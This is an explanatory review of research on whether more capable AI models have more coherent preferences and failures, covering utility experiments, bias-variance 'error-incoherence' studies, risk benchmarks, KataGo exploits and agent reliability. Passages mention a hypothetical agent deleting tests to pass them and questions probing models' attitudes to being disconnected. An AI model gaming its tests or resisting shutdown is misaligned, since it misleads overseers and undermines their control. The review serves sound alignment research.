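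So far, models' preferences seem to influence which options they pick or recommend more than how well they perform tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

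### How the findings can all be true

Avoiding circular preferences among short descriptions is a fairly easy test. A model can pass by giving each outcome a rough score for how good it sounds, which it could learn from ordinary text. The ladders are harder because the model must also preserve small differences when it compares each statement with something unrelated.

Consistency is even harder to achieve with amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model says that the person would pay at most 400 dollars for one flight and 300 dollars for another, and that both cost 250 dollars. These answers imply that the person would be indifferent between the flights if the first cost 100 dollars more. If the model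 says 40 dollars when asked directly for that price increase, no single set of values fits all its answers, even though they all rank the first flight higher. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements of this kind. The result shows that a model can rank options consistently while giving conflicting amounts. It does not show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, because they were judging somebody else's.

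Utility models can also treat inconsistent preferences as noise. Suppose a language model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 55 percent of the time. The best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 50 percent for each pair, so it treats the cycle as indifference and is off by only five percentage points. If most of the other outcomes are far apart in value, the fitted utilities will still predict the great majority of choices.

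Pooling answers from many conversations can mislead in the other direction, by producing circular preferences that occur in no single conversation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains that a model may switch between several transitive rankings, and that the combined answers can form a circle, just as the votes of a company's directors can. Pooling can also make a preference look stable when it differs between conversations. None of these experiments offered a model a series of trades, so they do not show directly whether it is exploitable.

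Training may also teach models to answer consistently. GLM-4.5 scored 79.5 percent on the ladders without reasoning, but a version that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, scored 10.1 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ajayi and colleagues read the early version's preferences from its internal probabilities, which can reveal tiny dips that an all-or-nothing answer would hide. But two other studies used training to give models new preferences without making them larger. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt two different attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model of the same size to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, raising its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

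### Whether more computation is the cause

The best support for the original argument comes from Mazeika and colleagues' findings on circles and gambles and Wang and colleagues' findings on Quora questions. Both studies compare models that differ in many ways at once, including size, training data, training methods and age. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the six least capable models all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable all had reasoning available. The correlation therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of size or better training.

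The reasoning comparisons by Ajayi and colleagues come closest to isolating computation, since the same model answers with and without extra steps. Scores increased for five of the six models, which fits the claim that limited computation reduces coherence, but GLM-4.5 became less consistent. The comparison changed more than the amount of computation, because the prompt told reasoning models to take their time and developers had trained the models to reason in particular ways. Reasoning was also either off or on, so the results do not show whether consistency keeps improving as a model reasons for longer.

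A larger difficulty is that coherent answers to these questions require very little computation. A program that gave each of the 500 outcomes a fixed score could answer every comparison at once without any circles. Language models already use far more computation than that for each answer, so their circles probably come from the lack of a stable scale rather than a lack of computation. The experiments therefore reveal little about decisions like the café owner's, in which finding a good choice takes a lot of computation and a fast method may have to violate the axioms.

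The results bear more directly on Yudkowsky's claim that capable agents will remove inconsistencies that are easy to avoid. The falling rate of circular preferences fits that claim, but the ladder results fit it less well, because people can already predict roughly where reasoning models will fail. On average, these models passed 89 percent of sequences about life and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Nobody has measured whether such failures make a model lose anything it would try to protect.

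A better test of the original argument would be to give one model the same prompt while gradually increasing how much it can reason, on decisions where more reasoning leads to better results. Researchers could then see whether the model's violations of the axioms disappear as its results improve, or remain, as Camara's theorems allow.

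## Whether more capable models fail in more consistent ways

A model that gets a task wrong may make the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. An agent that skillfully pursued the wrong goal would tend to err in the same direction each time, while an agent with no stable goal would not. Some researchers have therefore studied how consistent AI systems' failures are, to find out whether capable systems come to resemble maximizers.

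### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein surveyed a small group of scientists to test his hypothesis that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Four of them wrote lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), those six were asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

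Sohl-Dickstein had one group rank living creatures, machine learning models and organizations by intelligence and a separate group rank them by coherence, without telling either group his hypothesis. In all three categories, the entries that the first group considered more intelligent tended to be the ones that the second considered less coherent.

These are the opinions of eleven people with similar training. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests they interpreted the question differently. Some may have rated entities as less coherent for having many goals, even if the goals did not conflict. Others may have mistaken behavior they did not understand for incoherence. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people cannot explain. The reference to a single utility function is also ambiguous because some utility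 function fits any behavior, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot.

Even if the judgments are right, a less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of ability that applies 90 percent of them coherently would have an effectiveness of 90, while one with 1,000 units that applies only half would have an effectiveness of 500.

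### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein then worked with Hägele and colleagues to replace opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. The squared bias is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

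$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

The measure of inconsistency is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if the average answer is right and all the error comes from variation between answers.

The calculation is simplest for programming tasks. Suppose that a model's code passes a particular automatic test in a fraction *p* of attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

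$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

For a single test, dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so error-incoherence equals the pass rate, and a model that passes 99 percent of the time scores 0.99. For a set of tests, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error, so the tests the model fails most often have the most weight.

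Error-incoherence can therefore rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a better model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.60, although the better model makes fewer errors and its answers vary less.

Hägele and colleagues tested three reasoning models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used four kinds of task:

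- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used as a measure of capability.
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question, after checking that their estimates stabilized at about that number. For the multiple-choice exams, they used ten prompts with different sets of sample questions and ran each prompt three times, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. Some answers varied a great deal. For example, on one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

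### The effect of longer reasoning

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long each model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took on programming tasks, and found this rise for every model and kind of task.

On programming tasks, the models also made more errors when they took more actions, and their error-incoherence rose. This rise does not follow from the formula alone, since a lower pass rate on a single test would reduce error-incoherence. It means that, on longer tasks, a larger share of the failures came from tests that the model passed on some attempts and failed on others.

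Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence.

A critic on LessWrong offered another explanation for this result, which the experiment does not rule out. A short line of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, whereas a long one may lead to any of them. If so, the longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

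The convergence argument predicts what happens when an agent gets more computation. Attempts that happen to run long are a poor test of this prediction, because a model may reason for longer when it is confused. Deliberately increasing the amount of reasoning is a better test. When Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA, accuracy increased and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

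Combining several attempts had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For a model with a squared bias of 0.04, averaging six attempts would reduce the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.20.

Averaging several attempts is a clear case in which more computation removes inconsistency, as Omohundro would expect. But it doesn't correct mistakes the agent makes consistently, and it works only when the agent can make several attempts before committing to one. It can't help, for example, after an agent has already deleted a file.

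### The effect of model size

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by grouping MMLU questions according to how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up more of the remaining error there.

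They repeated the test with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Another critic pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions, and argued that the paper's abstract overemphasized the exceptions.

The strongest evidence that error-incoherence rises with size comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective before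 they learn to pursue it reliably.

That conclusion treats bias as a sign of the wrong objective. But a small network may be biased because it gets stuck halfway down and cannot continue, which critics say is different from aiming at the wrong point. The networks also always chose the most probable next digit, so each would repeat the same path from the same starting point. The variance in this experiment therefore comes from differences between starting points, whereas in the others it comes from differences between attempts at the same question.

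### Criticisms and the researchers' reply

The most common criticism is that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, while a model that is almost never wrong, with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001, scores about 0.999. If the second model pursued a harmful goal, its high score would not make it any safer.

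Some good strategies are also random. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each move with equal probability, and a measure of variance would count the variation in moves as noise. This does not affect the exams and programming tasks, where varying the answer has no advantage, but it would be a problem if the measure were applied to negotiation or competition.

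Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and revised their online summary, where they now describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding. They defended the measure itself, arguing that developers work hard to reduce total error but don't particularly try to control how it divides between bias and variance. They therefore consider it an open question how a very capable but imperfect system will fail, and they trust measured trends more than thought experiments to answer it.

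Hägele and colleagues' prediction that future failures will resemble industrial accidents applies only if training rewards roughly the right things. Bias can come from a model's failure to do what its training rewarded, or from training that rewarded the wrong thing. The researchers believe the second source was negligible in their experiments. But suppose developers reward a programming agent for passing tests, and it discovers that it can delete the tests. As the agent becomes more capable, it will do this more reliably, so its variance will shrink while the bias remains. The researchers worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate the error of capable models.

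### What variation implies about the axioms

An agent with circular preferences violates the axioms of expected utility, but its behavior has no variance if it always makes the same choice from each pair. An agent that satisfies the axioms can also vary its choices, because it may choose either of two options when it is indifferent between them. Most of these tasks test whether a model knows a fact or can write a program, which reveals little about how it ranks outcomes.

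Variation counts against maximization when one answer is clearly better by the agent's own standards. If an agent wants to repair a program and succeeds on seven attempts out of ten, it falls short of its own aim on the other three. But such variation need not be a fault in an agent with limited computation, since one of the best fast methods for Camara's problems makes some choices at random.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how models choose under uncertainty and how much their choices vary. They offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed payment of between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each offer 50 times. They used the answers to estimate the payment at which a model was indifferent between the two. An agent that cares only about the average number of tokens should take any payment above 10 and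 refuse any below it.

Among full-size OpenAI models, the estimate rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that always chose the option with the higher average payoff, and took the certain payment when the two were equal, would also be expected to produce an estimate of 9.49. With a few exceptions, the answers of newer and larger models also varied less between attempts and when the researchers changed the format of the question.

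Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. In support of this, older models came closer to the average when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. This fits the convergence argument well, since the models became more consistent as they got better at working out the answer.

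However, Mikaelson and colleagues also found equally stable behavior that did not favor the option with the better average outcome. In some stories, a bad outcome would trigger a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models avoided the risky option even when its average outcome was better, and rewording the story barely changed their answers. In other stories, the bad outcome was only a smaller amount of something, such as revenue, and it was unclear whether the model should maximize that amount or be careful. In these stories, small changes to the prompt shifted the answers. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that any single rule, applied every time, produces low variance. Stable choices are therefore evidence that a model follows some rule, but not that the rule is to maximize.

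Four leading models became more cautious as the average payoff rose from 10 dollars to 10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol chose according to the average payoff at 10 dollars, but at 10 million it accepted a certain payment about 8 percent below the average. Two less capable models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to the average payoff at all stakes. Caution is compatible with the axioms, as the bet with the last 4 pounds for the bus showed, so this does not make the leading models less coherent. However, their choices with small sums are a poor guide to their choices with large ones.

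### Consistent weaknesses in game-playing programs

A program can play a board game better than any human and still have a serious, consistent weakness. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is about to capture a large ring of its stones. A program that exploited this won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

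The weakness has been hard to remove. In 2024, members of the same group tested three defenses, including training KataGo on games against its attackers. Some defenses stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of it.

KataGo's mistake is nearly all bias, in the terms of Hägele and colleagues, because it recurs whenever an opponent sets up the right position. The mistake also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that people will be unable to predict a highly optimized agent's damaging incoherences. People can predict this damaging error in a player far stronger than they are, although misjudging a ring of stones does not by itself violate the axioms. The comparison is limited because people discovered the weakness by training another program to find it, and because KataGo, unlike the advanced agents Yudkowsky expects, cannot examine or redesign itself.

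In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr reported that a superhuman chess program was inconsistent in the usual sense, sometimes giving opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. A program could repeat both evaluations every time, so a tester would have to ask the same question in different forms, as well as repeat it, to find the contradiction.

### Reliability on easy questions

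*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models with both repeated tries and families of four closely related questions. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

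Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The models differed much more in how reliably they could do these tasks than in whether they could do them at all. In a representative group of 12, every model solved at least 98.5 percent of the families when it had several chances, but the share that a model solved consistently ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

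The test exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. They found that 73 percent of wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where more reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Using more computing power for reasoning may therefore do little to make a model consistent on these tasks.

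### Reliability on long tasks

Agents that work through many steps have improved less. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability combines the consistency of results, actions and costs with how well a model handles changed conditions and predicts its own failures.

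For the consistency of results, Rabanser and colleagues use the formula (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For a single task that an agent either passes or fails, this can be compared with error-incoherence and with the chance of four successes in a row:

| Success rate | Error-incoherence | Consistency of results | Four successes in a row |
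|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 96% |

The formula of Rabanser and colleagues measures how much an agent's results vary, while that of Hägele and colleagues measures how much of the agent's error comes from that variation. An agent whose success rate rises from 50 to 99 percent becomes more consistent by the first formula and more incoherent by the second.

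A small chance of error at each step matters more on a long task, as does a small chance of switching aims. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) analyzes 10,664 runs by nine models and finds that success declined as tasks lengthened, except on tasks that were trivial for the model. An agent that can finish much longer tasks must therefore have become more consistent within each attempt or better at correcting its mistakes. Critics of Hägele and colleagues make this point when they note that AI companies are deliberately training models for long projects.

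It is harder to determine whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. The research organization METR measures how an agent's success rate declines as tasks take people longer. Several analysts inferred from such curves that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves cannot establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, and it has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10 percent chance in each hour of an easy one. It will fail in 30 percent of tasks in the first hour, 24 percent of the remaining tasks in the second, and 19 percent of those still remaining in the third. The failure rate falls even though the risk within each task is constant, because hard tasks tend to fail sooner and a growing share of the remaining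 tasks are easy.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao applied this method to one release of METR's data, the results for five leading models counted against a steady or falling risk of failure. That conclusion relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising risk within tasks would fit the finding of Hägele and colleagues that variance builds up over long sequences of actions, but the data could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

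Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of the sets of runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. Another analysis found that the task length at which agents have an even chance of success is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if four runs must all succeed. For example, an agent with an even chance of completing a two-hour task once would have an even chance of completing a task of about 50 minutes four times in a row.

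The high rate of unanimous results suggests that whether an agent succeeds depends more on the task than on chance. But it does not establish that the agent fails in a consistent way. An agent that fails a task eight times may have made a different mistake each time, and only repeating the same mistake would suggest that it was steadily pursuing something other than what its users wanted.
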